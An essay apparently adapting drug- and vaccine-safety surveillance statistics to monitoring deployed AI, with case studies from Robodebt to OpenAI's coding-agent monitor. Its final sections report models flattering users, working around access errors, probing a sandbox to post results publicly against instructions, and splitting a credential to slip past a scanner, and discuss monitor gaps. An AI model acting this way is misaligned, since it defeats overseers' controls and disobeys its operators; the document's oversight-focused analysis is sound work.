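The older kind of monitoring relies on spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and manufacturers send in when they suspect that a drug has harmed someone. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (Suling and Pigeot, 2012) explains that these databases don't show how many people took the drug, because nobody reports the patients who took it and stayed well. Twenty reports of liver failure could therefore come from a thousand users or from ten million.

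Analysts therefore ask whether an event makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. Suppose a database holds the following.

| | Reports of liver failure | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 400 | 5% |
| All other drugs | 500 | 50,000 | 1% |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the first share divided by the second:

PRR = (20/400) / (500/50,000) = 5

*A simulation-based comparison of drug-drug interaction signal detection methods* credits the ratio to Evans and colleagues, who published it in 2001. The usual thresholds for a signal are a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what we would expect if the drug and the event were unrelated. If they were, it would exceed 4 by chance about one time in 20. In the example it is about 62. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance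 Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* applies these thresholds to Japanese reports on antibiotics, and adds the Benjamini-Hochberg correction because it tests many combinations.

The ratio compares shares of reports, so a ratio of 5 does not mean that the drug multiplies the risk of liver failure by five. A drug that caused every side effect twice as often as other drugs would have a ratio of 1 for each, because each side effect's share of its reports would be normal. A drug that causes one side effect and rarely any others can have a high ratio for that side effect even if it is very uncommon.

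Ratios based on few reports are also unstable. Suling and Pigeot point out that a database with 15,000 drugs and 15,000 kinds of event yields 225 million tables like the one above, and a single report can produce a huge ratio in any of them. Bayesian methods deal with this by first assuming that most drugs do not cause most events, and moving away from that assumption only as reports accumulate. A simple version adds half a report to both the observed and the expected count before dividing.

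| Observed reports | Expected reports | Plain ratio | Shrunken ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 40 | 5 | 4.95 |

The ratio based on a single report no longer stands out, while the ratio based on 200 reports barely changes. More elaborate methods, such as the Multi-item Gamma-Poisson Shrinker, use the whole database to estimate how much to shrink each ratio.

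### Missing, prompted and masked reports

Doctors and patients report only a small part of the harm drugs cause. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported. This distorts the proportional reporting ratio less than one might expect. If doctors became ten times less likely to report anything, both shares in the table would stay the same. The ratio also hardly changes if doctors rarely report one kind of event, provided they neglect it equally for every drug. But a tenfold drop in reporting would leave the drug with 2 reports of liver failure instead of 20, below the minimum of three.

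Publicity distorts the ratio more, because it increases reports of one event for one drug. Suppose a newspaper links the drug to liver failure, and doctors send in 40 reports they would not otherwise have sent. Liver failure now accounts for 60 of the drug's 440 reports, and the ratio rises from 5 to nearly 14, although the drug is no more dangerous than before.

Masking works in the opposite direction. Suppose the database also contains a drug notorious for liver failure, which appears in 1,500 of its 2,000 reports. Liver failure then accounts for 2,000 of the comparison group's 52,000 reports, or 3.8%, and the first drug's ratio falls from 5 to 1.3, below the threshold. Analysts can leave the notorious drug out and recalculate the ratio, but only if they notice it.

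These biases are hard to separate in practice. In early 2005 the United States began giving adolescents a new vaccine against meningococcal disease. By that summer the national reporting system had received four reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary, and the authorities issued national alerts. By September 2006 there were 15 reports among people aged 11 to 19. The rise from 4 to 15 is weak evidence about the vaccine's risk, because by then more adolescents had been vaccinated and the authorities had told doctors what to look for.

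### Weekly tests on health records

Health records do have a denominator, because they include people who took a drug and stayed well. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), combines the records of several large health plans. *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events* (Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2007) describes how the project used these records to check the meningococcal vaccine every week. Eight health plans updated their files on vaccinations and diagnoses, and the researchers counted certain diagnoses in the 42 days after each injection. For the main analysis, they chose outcomes that were serious, clearly defined, biologically plausible and already present in doctors' reports. Earlier pilots had suggested that vague outcomes would produce false signals.

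Checking every week calls for a sequential test. The CDC had first tried Wald's, which can miss a harm if the user guesses the wrong increase in risk. Martin Kulldorff and colleagues therefore developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test, which uses whichever increase best fits the data so far. Let c be the number of cases observed, μ the number expected if the vaccine does nothing, and r the factor by which it multiplies the risk. For Poisson counts, the likelihood ratio is

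r^c · e^(−(r − 1)μ)

This is largest when r = c/μ, so the logarithm of the best-fitting ratio is

LLR = c·ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

when c is greater than μ, and zero otherwise. A signal occurs when the LLR passes a critical value. Users choose this value so that the chance of any false signal during the whole period of surveillance is, for example, 5%. They also have to fix the end of that period in advance, usually as a number of expected cases.

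For low blood platelets after the meningococcal vaccine, the critical value of the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) was 2.86. One case appeared in week 12, when the researchers expected about 0.08, and the LLR rose to 1.58. Two cases that week would have raised it to 4.45, enough for a signal. By week 106 there were two cases against an expected 0.73, and the LLR was only 0.74. Because two early cases can be enough for a signal, some vaccine-monitoring schemes also require a minimum number of cases.

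A second version of the test compares vaccinated people with matched people who visited a doctor without getting the vaccine. If the vaccine is harmless, each new case is equally likely to fall in either group. The first three cases of facial paralysis were all in the vaccinated group, which gave an LLR of 3·ln(2), or 2.08. Five in a row would have exceeded the critical value of 2.89, but the fourth case was in the comparison group, and the LLR later fell to zero.

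The Datalink found no Guillain-Barré syndrome among about 120,000 vaccinated adolescents. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review by Pfizer staff, counts this as an early success for the system. But at the background rate that Lieu and colleagues used, only about 0.2 cases would be expected in that many people within 42 days. Even if the vaccine had multiplied the risk by five, there would have been about a 38% chance of seeing no cases, so the result was weak evidence of safety at that stage.

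The expected count can also be wrong. When the Datalink's researchers first tried sequential tests, they used an old whooping-cough vaccine that they expected to cause more seizures than its replacement. The data appeared to show the reverse. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, an account of the project's early lessons, attributes this error to strong trends in recorded seizure rates, which most likely arose because the health plans had become better at collecting data. An AI operator can cause the same error by improving its complaint form or classifier.

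### Seizures after the combined vaccine

The Datalink's first confirmed signal was for the combined measles and chickenpox vaccine. Children in the health plans began receiving it in early 2006, and weekly analysis started in 2007. The signal appeared in the week of February 11, 2007, according to the medical news site MDedge. By then the plans had given 25,779 doses, and 59 children had had seizures within 42 days, compared with an expected 38. With these counts, the formula above gives an LLR of about 5.

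The researchers then found that the seizures clustered 7 to 10 days after the injection, when measles vaccines are known to cause fever. In February 2008 they told the CDC's vaccine advisory committee that the risk of seizures was roughly twice as high with the combined vaccine as with separate injections given on the same day. The committee withdrew its preference for the combined vaccine. According to the CDC, the committee also considered the availability of separate vaccines and the limited supply of the combined one. The decision came a year after the signal and nearly two and a half years after the vaccine was licensed.

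A larger study confirmed the result by comparing 83,107 children who had received the combined vaccine with 376,354 who had received separate ones. The risk of a seizure 7 to 10 days after vaccination was 1.98 times as high with the combined vaccine (95% interval 1.43 to 2.73), or one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses. Staff who did not know which vaccine a child had received read 451 medical charts and confirmed that 87% of the cases were seizures caused by fever. The researchers also checked the 113 manufacturing lots at the largest health plan and found that the excess was not confined to particular lots. They again found an increase when they compared the days just after vaccination with later days for the same children, which removes the effect of lasting differences between children.

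The effect measured when a signal first appears is usually an overestimate, because a signal is more likely when chance has added a few cases. The excess in February 2007 was 21 seizures. The later estimate implies about 11 for the same number of doses, though the two figures count seizures in slightly different ways.

The Datalink's health plans also covered only about 1.7% of American children under six. If doctors elsewhere used the vaccine equally often, each extra seizure in the Datalink corresponded to nearly 60 nationally. Similarly, a CUSUM designed to detect a 20% rise in an AI system's outcome rate gives an alarm after about 73 excess outcomes if the overseer counts everything. With only 1.7% of the traffic monitored, about 4,300 excess outcomes would occur across all traffic before the alarm. An operator can avoid this problem by logging every decision.

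### Signals that were harder to confirm

In January 2023 the CDC and the FDA announced that the Datalink had produced a signal for stroke among people aged 65 and over who had received Pfizer's bivalent COVID-19 booster. The signal had appeared about three months after the booster was introduced. Strokes were more common in the first three weeks after the injection than in the following three. Other sources, including Medicare records and the Veterans Affairs database, did not show the same excess, and the agencies left their recommendation unchanged. Later research mostly found no overall increase, although some analyses found a higher risk among people who had received a strong flu vaccine at the same visit.

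A comparison like this can produce a signal either because the first weeks had too many strokes or because the later weeks had unusually few. People who get a vaccine early can also differ from those who get it later. Gandhi and colleagues cite Shingrix, a shingles vaccine, as a case of bias in early surveillance. Early data pointed to a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which did not persist as surveillance continued. But the FDA added a warning about the syndrome to the vaccine's label in 2021, after a study of Medicare patients found a small increase in risk, so a signal that shrinks may still reflect some real harm.

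Their review also found that 12 of 18 recent studies using rapid surveillance reported signals without any stronger follow-up study. Rapid methods adjust for few differences between people, so *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* recommends following them with a large, well-designed cohort study.

### Could surveillance have caught rofecoxib sooner?

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx from May 1999 until September 2004, when it withdrew the drug because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. More than 80 million people had taken it by then. Researchers have since used old records to estimate how soon surveillance could have detected the harm.

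Moslemzadeh and colleagues ran two studies using British family doctors' records. A case-control study compared 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar users who had not. A case-crossover study compared each patient's use of the drug in the three months before the event with their use in earlier periods. They also cite a Danish study that used two other designs. The table compares their results with what actually happened.

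| Evidence | Time after launch |
|---|---|
| Heart-attack admissions at two Boston hospitals | 8 months |
| Clinical trial submitted to the FDA | 13 months |
| Danish records, case-time-control design | 1.5 years |
| British records, case-crossover design | 2 years |
| Warning added to the drug's label | 2.9 years |
| British records, case-control design | 3 years |
| Danish records, cohort design | 3.5 years |
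| Withdrawal | 5.3 years |

The fastest result is also the least convincing. *The Tell-Tale Heart* reports that heart attack admissions at the two hospitals were two standard deviations above normal in January 2000, which would happen by chance about one time in 40. The excess disappeared within a month of the drug's withdrawal, which makes the finding more persuasive, but nobody could have known that in 2000.

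The British result after two years should also be treated with some caution. The case-crossover study put the risk at 3.94 times normal after two years but only 1.83 times over the whole period. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that this design exaggerates risk while a drug is becoming more popular, because patients are more likely to be taking it than they were a few months earlier. The Danish case-time-control design corrects for such trends and still found the association after a year and a half, so growing popularity probably doesn't fully explain it.

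All these researchers knew which drug and which harm to examine. A fairer test also includes harmless drugs. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) applied the maximised test to five known harms and two drug-event combinations believed to be harmless, using the records of nine health plans. The test produced signals for four of the five harms, between 13 and 39 months after surveillance began, and for neither of the harmless combinations.

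Spontaneous reports were especially weak for rofecoxib, because a heart attack in a 74-year-old does not make a doctor suspect a painkiller. They worked much better for an early rotavirus vaccine that caused a rare bowel obstruction in babies, because people notice when a strange illness soon follows an injection. When Lieu and colleagues ran the maximised test on old data for that vaccine, it signalled after 16 weeks, in May 1999, about when doctors' reports were already revealing the problem. Outcome rates are most useful for harms that look ordinary individually, such as a heart attack or a refused insurance claim.

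Faster surveillance might not have shortened rofecoxib's time on the market by much. The trial submitted in June 2000 had already found heart attacks in 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, people at first attributed the difference to a protective effect of naproxen. The warning on the label came almost two years after the submission, and withdrawal more than four years after it, following a trial against a placebo. A signal from health records in 2001 would have made the naproxen theory harder to believe, since the case-crossover design did not compare rofecoxib with naproxen, but it would not have forced anyone to act.

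### From signal to action

Suling and Pigeot describe how analysts usually handle signals. They first remove signals for side effects that are already well known or medically implausible, which saves a lot of work but can discard a real discovery. They then rank the remaining signals by how dangerous they could be. The most serious signals lead to confirmatory studies and perhaps a halt in sales. Analysts keep monitoring the others or close the case. Regulators can also add a warning or, as with the combined vaccine, stop preferring one product to another. That response was mild, as was the harm, and it was easy because children could get the same protection from separate injections.

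The EU's Medical Device Regulation makes manufacturers responsible for detecting some trends themselves. Since May 2021, Article 88 has required them to report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and could expose people to unacceptable risk. For example, if a manufacturer of software that reads X-rays expects 40 minor incidents a quarter and learns of 60, the count is more than three standard deviations above expectation. The manufacturer may have to report the trend even though none of the 60 incidents would be reportable alone.

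This is close to a legal duty to monitor an outcome rate, and it applies to AI that counts as a medical device. It also handles trivial changes sensibly by requiring more than statistical significance. However, the manufacturer writes the surveillance plan, which sets the statistical method, the observation period and the foreseeable frequency of incidents. If the plan had set that frequency at 55 incidents a quarter, 60 would not be a significant rise. National authorities may assess trend reports themselves and require action, but they depend on the manufacturer to send them.

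The manufacturer in turn depends on hospitals to report incidents. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that these reports will probably not be enough to monitor software that clears X-rays without a radiologist, because hospitals report few incidents involving devices. It suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the scans the software called normal.

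### Algorithmovigilance

In 2021 the medical informatics researcher Peter Embi proposed extending drug safety monitoring to the algorithms used in health care, which he called "algorithmovigilance". More recent papers have tried to turn the idea into procedures. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* proposes that, before using a system, hospitals write a plan that records its baseline performance and sets out alert thresholds, who is responsible and when to go back to an earlier version. It also proposes counting complaints, safety events and patients wrongly excluded from care, as well as using technical measures of drift. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* suggests tracking how often doctors override the algorithm. Hospitals could count overrides within hours, although an override may mean that the doctor was wrong rather than the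 algorithm.

Some hospitals already work this way. *State of the AI* describes a radiology group that began writing a separate monitoring plan for each of its own algorithms in 2024. But *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample from that year in which only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it, and most of those did not check continuously for drift. The proposals also cover less than their name suggests. Dolin and colleagues leave out language models because they consider monitoring unsolved even for simpler systems that predict a diagnosis or a risk. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) likewise limit their review of post-development monitoring, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, to clinical AI.

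The Datalink's approach should transfer fairly well to algorithms used within a hospital. The patient's record can show both that an algorithm was involved and what happened afterwards. Staff keep that record for their own purposes, so the algorithm's maker does not control the count of outcomes. Hospitals would need to store the model's version with each decision, much as health plans store a vaccine's lot number, so that investigators could trace an excess of bad outcomes to one version.

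The type of use also matters. Gandhi and colleagues found no recent study that applied rapid surveillance to drugs other than vaccines. They suggest that vaccines suit it better because exposure is brief, most reactions follow within a known period, and many people receive a new vaccine quickly. An AI system that decides insurance claims has similar advantages for monitoring. A companion chatbot that someone talks to every evening for two years is more like a long-term drug, because any harm may build up slowly and have many other possible causes.

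A chatbot that people use at home is unlikely to appear in hospital records. An outside regulator might have only complaints, and the operator might not disclose how many people use the chatbot. The proportional reporting ratio would then be a reasonable starting point. If 5% of complaints about one chatbot concerned dangerous advice on medicines, against 1% for the others, the regulator would have a good reason to demand the operator's logs. Publicity and masking would distort this ratio too, and a chatbot that was worse than its rivals in every respect would not stand out.

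### A product that keeps changing

The largest difference between drugs and AI systems is that a drug's formula normally stays the same after approval. If a drug is harmful in its fifth year, it was probably just as harmful in its first, so researchers can pool all the data since its launch, as the maximised test does. When operators update an AI system, however, data from before the update can hide a new fault.

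Suppose an overseer uses the maximised test on the invented system, with a baseline of 100 harmful decisions a day and a critical value of 5. How long the test takes to signal then depends on when the rate rises to 120 a day.

| When the rate rises to 120 a day | Approximate time from the rise to the signal |
|---|---|
| At launch | 3 days |
| After 100 normal days | 17 days |
| After 365 normal days | 32 days |

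Days of normal behaviour weaken the signal, as they do in any test of the average since launch. Instead of switching to a CUSUM, the overseer could restart the maximised test with every new version, which would also link any signal to a particular release.

Restarting the test for each version has drawbacks when updates are frequent. If releases are weekly and each has a 5% chance of a false signal, the overseer should expect two or three false signals a year. If a version raised the rate by only 5%, the test would take about 40 days to detect it, and the operator would have replaced that version long before then. If later versions kept the same fault, each new test would start without the evidence already collected. The overseer therefore also needs a count that continues across versions, measured against a fixed baseline.

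Updating an AI system can change who uses it and for what. If a new version handles complex claims better, an insurer will probably send it more of them, and the first people to try a new chatbot are unlikely to be typical users. Comparing outcomes before and after the update therefore cannot separate its effect from that of the change in users and cases. Vaccine researchers face a similar problem and have to rely on statistical adjustment or on comparing people with their own past, whereas an AI operator can keep randomly chosen users or cases on the old version for comparison. The operator can also roll back a harmful update within hours, which is impossible with a drug a patient has already taken.

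## What deployed AI systems have shown so far

Automated systems have already harmed people on a large scale. For each case, we can ask whether a measurable rate moved, who noticed first, how long that took, and whether a limit set on the rate in advance would have raised an alarm earlier. The answer to the last question is always a reconstruction, because there is no sign that anyone had set such a limit. Reconstructions tend to make the method look better than it is, because anyone who attempts one already knows where to look, as did the researchers who tested charts on data about Shipman's patients.

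### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's welfare authorities ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The authorities compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. If the two did not match and the person could not produce payslips, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. The software would calculate her income as $1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported earning nothing, and bill her for benefits she had been entitled to.

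In late 2016, the number of people the authorities contacted about possible debts rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. In a reconstruction, an alarm set at 444, three standard deviations above the old weekly average of 385, would have gone off in the new system's first full week. But the alarm would probably have changed nothing, because the scheme was meant to increase the number of contacts and the government had already included the expected savings in its budget.

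The share of letters sent to people who owed nothing would have been a better measure. By January 2017 officials acknowledged this was about one in five. The true share was probably higher, because people who did not reply received a bill anyway. If the government had promised to suspend the scheme once the share passed 5%, it would have had to do so within months of the full launch. This too is a reconstruction, and it assumes the government would have kept its promise.

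The people who received the letters noticed the problem first, and newspapers were reporting their stories by the end of 2016. Members of the appeals tribunal began setting aside debts based on averaging in March 2017, but the authorities carried on. They stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, days before the Federal Court declared one such debt unlawful, and in 2020 the government agreed to repay $721 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had doubted the legality of averaging as early as 2014. There were plenty of warnings, but no one was obliged to act on them.

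Automation was only part of the cause. Officials chose the averaging rule and required recipients to disprove the debts, and staff had sometimes used averaging before the scheme began. The software let the authorities apply the rule to hundreds of thousands of people with very little checking.

### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began handling unemployment benefits in October 2013. It compared what claimants and employers had reported and sent the claimant a questionnaire about each mismatch. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without staff reviewing the case. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

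In its first year, the system used by Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency produced about five times the usual number of fraud findings. The agency later reviewed the findings from October 2013 to August 2015 and reported in 2017 how many it had reversed.

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The software with some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |

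Staff took part in the cases in the second row and still reached the wrong result nearly half the time, so automation was not the sole cause of the errors. Staff may have relied on the same mismatches and unanswered questionnaires.

Claimants and their lawyers noticed the errors first and sued in federal court in April 2015. The agency stopped making fully automatic findings that August, 22 months after the launch. The official count of errors took two more years.

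If the agency had normally made about 5,000 fraud findings a year, or roughly 100 a week, an alarm set at 130 a week would have gone off, because the system was making about 500. As in Australia, though, the agency had bought the software partly to catch more fraud, so managers could have taken the rise as evidence that it worked. To find out whether the findings were correct, someone would have had to read the files. With 85% of the automatic findings wrong, the chance that fewer than half of ten randomly chosen ones would be wrong is about one in 700, so an afternoon spent checking ten files would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

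A limit on successful appeals would have been less reliable. People who never saw the questionnaire often did not see the finding either, and learned of it only when the state took their tax refund. By then the deadline to appeal had usually passed.

### Refusals of care after hospital

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that the US government pays to cover older people. Many require approval for post-acute care, such as a stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation hospital after a patient leaves hospital. *Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on insurers' internal documents and gives the share of these requests that UnitedHealthcare, the largest insurer, refused. The last two columns below are a reconstruction that assumes 1,000 requests a month.

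| Year | Share refused | Refusals per 1,000 requests | Standard deviations above the 2020 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.9% | 109 | – |
| 2021 | 16.3% | 163 | 5.5 |
| 2022 | 22.7% | 227 | 12 |

Judging from public information, patients and their doctors noticed the problem first. Journalists at the medical news site STAT reported on insurers' use of algorithms in March 2023, and the subcommittee asked for documents that May. The public learned the refusal rates almost four years after they began to rise, although the insurer could have calculated them at any time.

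Whether a limit would have given an earlier alarm depends on the baseline. Suppose the rate climbed steadily during 2021 by 5.4 percentage points a year. A limit three standard deviations above the 2020 average would have triggered an alarm after about seven months. A monitor that compared each month with the previous three would probably not have triggered one, because its baseline would have risen with the rate, leaving a gap of only 0.9 points, less than one standard deviation.

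The role of automation is harder to establish than in Michigan. During this period UnitedHealthcare was handing over management of post-acute care to naviHealth, a sister company that used an algorithm to predict how long patients would need it. The company maintained that the algorithm did not make coverage decisions. The 2020 baseline may also be unusually low, because insurers had relaxed their approval rules for part of the pandemic. But a low baseline can't be the whole explanation, because the subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for nursing homes was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019, before the pandemic.

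A refusal can also be correct. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a study of 250 refusals that large Medicare Advantage insurers had made during one week in June 2019. Reviewers found that 13% were wrongful because the requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If 13% of UnitedHealthcare's post-acute refusals had been wrongful throughout, wrongful refusals would have risen from about 14 to 30 per 1,000 requests. If the additional refusals had all been correct, the wrongful share would have fallen to about 6%. A new sample of 250 refusals would usually have been enough to distinguish the two cases, and regulators could have used an alarm on the refusal rate to decide when to take one.

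### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. The updated model praised poor ideas and endorsed users' doubts and angry impulses. Users noticed within two days and posted examples on social media. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had done well in its standard tests and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the test and trial results were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

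Part of the problem was that the update's training had used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give answers. A forum post, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, traces the flattery to these ratings. People often like flattery, so training on their ratings can make a model more flattering while improving its ratings. An alarm set to go off when the share of thumbs-down ratings passed a limit would therefore probably not have gone off, or would have gone off only after users noticed the flattery. An overseer can't rely on a count that the operator also uses as a training target.

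A more specific count would have worked well. Suppose OpenAI had kept 500 prompts in which a user states a mistaken opinion, and the old model agreed with the user in 50 of them. If the updated model had agreed in 100, the difference would have been more than seven standard deviations, which would have raised an alarm before any user saw the flattering answers. But OpenAI would have needed to choose flattery as something to measure, and it acknowledged that none of the tests it used to decide whether a model was ready measured it.

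Restoring the old version also only returned the rate to its earlier level. According to the forum post, GPT-4o contributed to delusions and suicides even after the rollback. The post is an opinion piece that its author wrote in an afternoon, so it does not prove this. But if the earlier version already flattered people too much, an alarm that detects changes from that version could not have caught the problem.

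OpenAI has a method of finding misbehaviour from users' reactions that does not require users to press a feedback button. Sheahan had AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for users who became more frustrated or upset, then work out whether the model had done anything to cause it. In one case, the model had promised to work in the background and deliver a result, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. In another, it wrote a spreadsheet program that deleted entire rows when the user might have meant only certain cells.

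Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. They are therefore a good place to look for new problems, but a poor basis for estimating the total number of violations. If users' moods worsened in one conversation in ten, those conversations would contain only about 18% of all violations. Flattery would often be missed because it tends to please people. Sheahan also notes that OpenAI does not use users' mood as a training target, which avoids repeating the mistake it made with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

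### Three faults in Claude

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributed the decline to three separate faults in the systems that run the models, not to any change in the models themselves.

| Fault | Began | Main models affected | Anthropic's first fix |
|---|---|---|---|
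| Some requests went to servers meant for very long conversations | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | September 4 |
| Misconfigured servers sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| A compiler error sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration | August 25 | Haiku 3.5 | September 4 |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change.

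Users noticed the decline before Anthropic did. Anthropic said its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It added that privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and that the reports seemed inconsistent because the three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms.

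A calculation with assumed rates suggests that the routing fault would have been very hard to detect from an overall rate. Suppose that 5% of normal answers are bad and that sending a request to the wrong servers raises this to 15%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall rate rises to 5.08%, which is less than one extra bad answer in a test of 1,000 questions. In a million answers there would be 800 more bad ones than expected, or 3.7 standard deviations, but if the normal rate varied from day to day by even 2% of its value, the increase would be indistinguishable from normal variation. Counting the 8,000 misrouted requests separately would have made the fault obvious, because about 1,200 of the answers would have been bad instead of 400. An operator can make this comparison if it thinks of breaking down its rates by server.

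The stray characters would have been easier to detect. Thai characters almost never belong in an answer to an English question, so a limit on such answers could have been set very low and would probably have been crossed within hours. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters. A limit on complaints would probably have triggered an alarm around August 29, more than three weeks after the first fault began and only a few days before the first fix. Anthropic already had that information but lacked a quick way to find the cause. It said it would run its evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users, which should help it find causes faster.

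### OpenAI's counts of flagged coding sessions

The most detailed figures from 2026 concern the AI agents that OpenAI's employees use to write code. A monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each session afterwards, including the agent's private reasoning, then gives suspicious sessions a severity level and sends them to people for review. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (IT Brief UK, 2026) summarises the results from the first five months, which OpenAI published in March 2026. The monitor had read tens of millions of sessions. It rated about 1,000 as moderate severity and gave no real session the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

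These are counts of flagged sessions, and the company has someone investigate each one. A different approach would be to act on a change in the rate. About 1,000 alerts in five months is 6.7 a day, and an overseer could decide in advance to halt the newest version of the agent if there were 15 or more in one day. If alerts were independent, this rule would give a false alarm about every nine months and would detect a doubling of the rate in about three days. It could work even if each alert looked like a minor lapse.

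The published figures are too rough to use as a baseline. "Tens of millions" could mean 20 million sessions or 90 million, so the rate could be anywhere from one in 20,000 to one in 90,000. Many of the alerts also came from employees who were deliberately trying to provoke misbehaviour. A short burst of such testing could set off the alarm, so the overseer would have to count those sessions separately. The number of sessions will also grow as employees use the agents more.

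The monitor flagged no sessions at the highest level, which is encouraging. If there were 30 million sessions, the rate of sessions flagged at that level is below one in 10 million with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. The rate of actual scheming could be higher, since the monitor may miss some. If it recognised only one case in ten, the bound would be one in a million, or up to 30 cases in those five months. OpenAI says it cannot yet measure confidently how much the monitor misses in real use. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported independently, but employees mostly report things that are easy to notice. It also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, though OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several respects.

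Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mainly in unusual or local setups. Most monitoring schemes leave a much larger gap. But if the total was 30 million sessions, up to 30,000 were not monitored, and agents may have the most freedom in unusual setups.

A rate can be useful even without a limit, because it can show that a correction is incomplete. In one of the incidents, an agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including splitting a suspicious piece of code into harmless-looking steps. This case prompted OpenAI to change the wording of the agent's instructions, which it found had encouraged the behaviour. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop, IT Brief UK reports.

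### Suspensions after individual incidents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company stopped using one of its models. The model could work on a problem for very long periods, and only a limited number of employees had access. In one test, it was looking for a faster way to train a small language model. It was told to post the result only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the public project's rules required results to be submitted on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then submitted its result publicly.

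In another case, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never received it whole. It wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner. An overseer counting the scanner's alerts would have seen fewer as the model got better at avoiding it.

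OpenAI suspended access because of incidents like these. A limit on a rate probably would not have triggered sooner, because the overseer would likely have had few sessions, no earlier model with comparable persistence to use as a baseline, and perhaps only a handful of incidents. A limit of one event, such as a single escape from the sandbox, would have triggered immediately. OpenAI does not give the dates of the incidents, so we can't tell how long it took to suspend access.

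Long sessions affect the denominator as long conversations do, but much more strongly. If the risk per hour is small and constant, a 100-hour session is about 100 times as likely to include an evasion as a one-hour session. For this model the risk per hour probably rose too, because earlier models stopped when they met a restriction. An overseer would need the rates both per session and per hour to separate the effect of longer sessions from that of a higher hourly risk.

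Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The model did not always attempt the same thing in the replay, so some of the improvement could be due to chance. OpenAI had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since restoring access. This is hard to interpret without the number of sessions, because even after 300 sessions with no serious evasion, the rate could still be as high as 1%.

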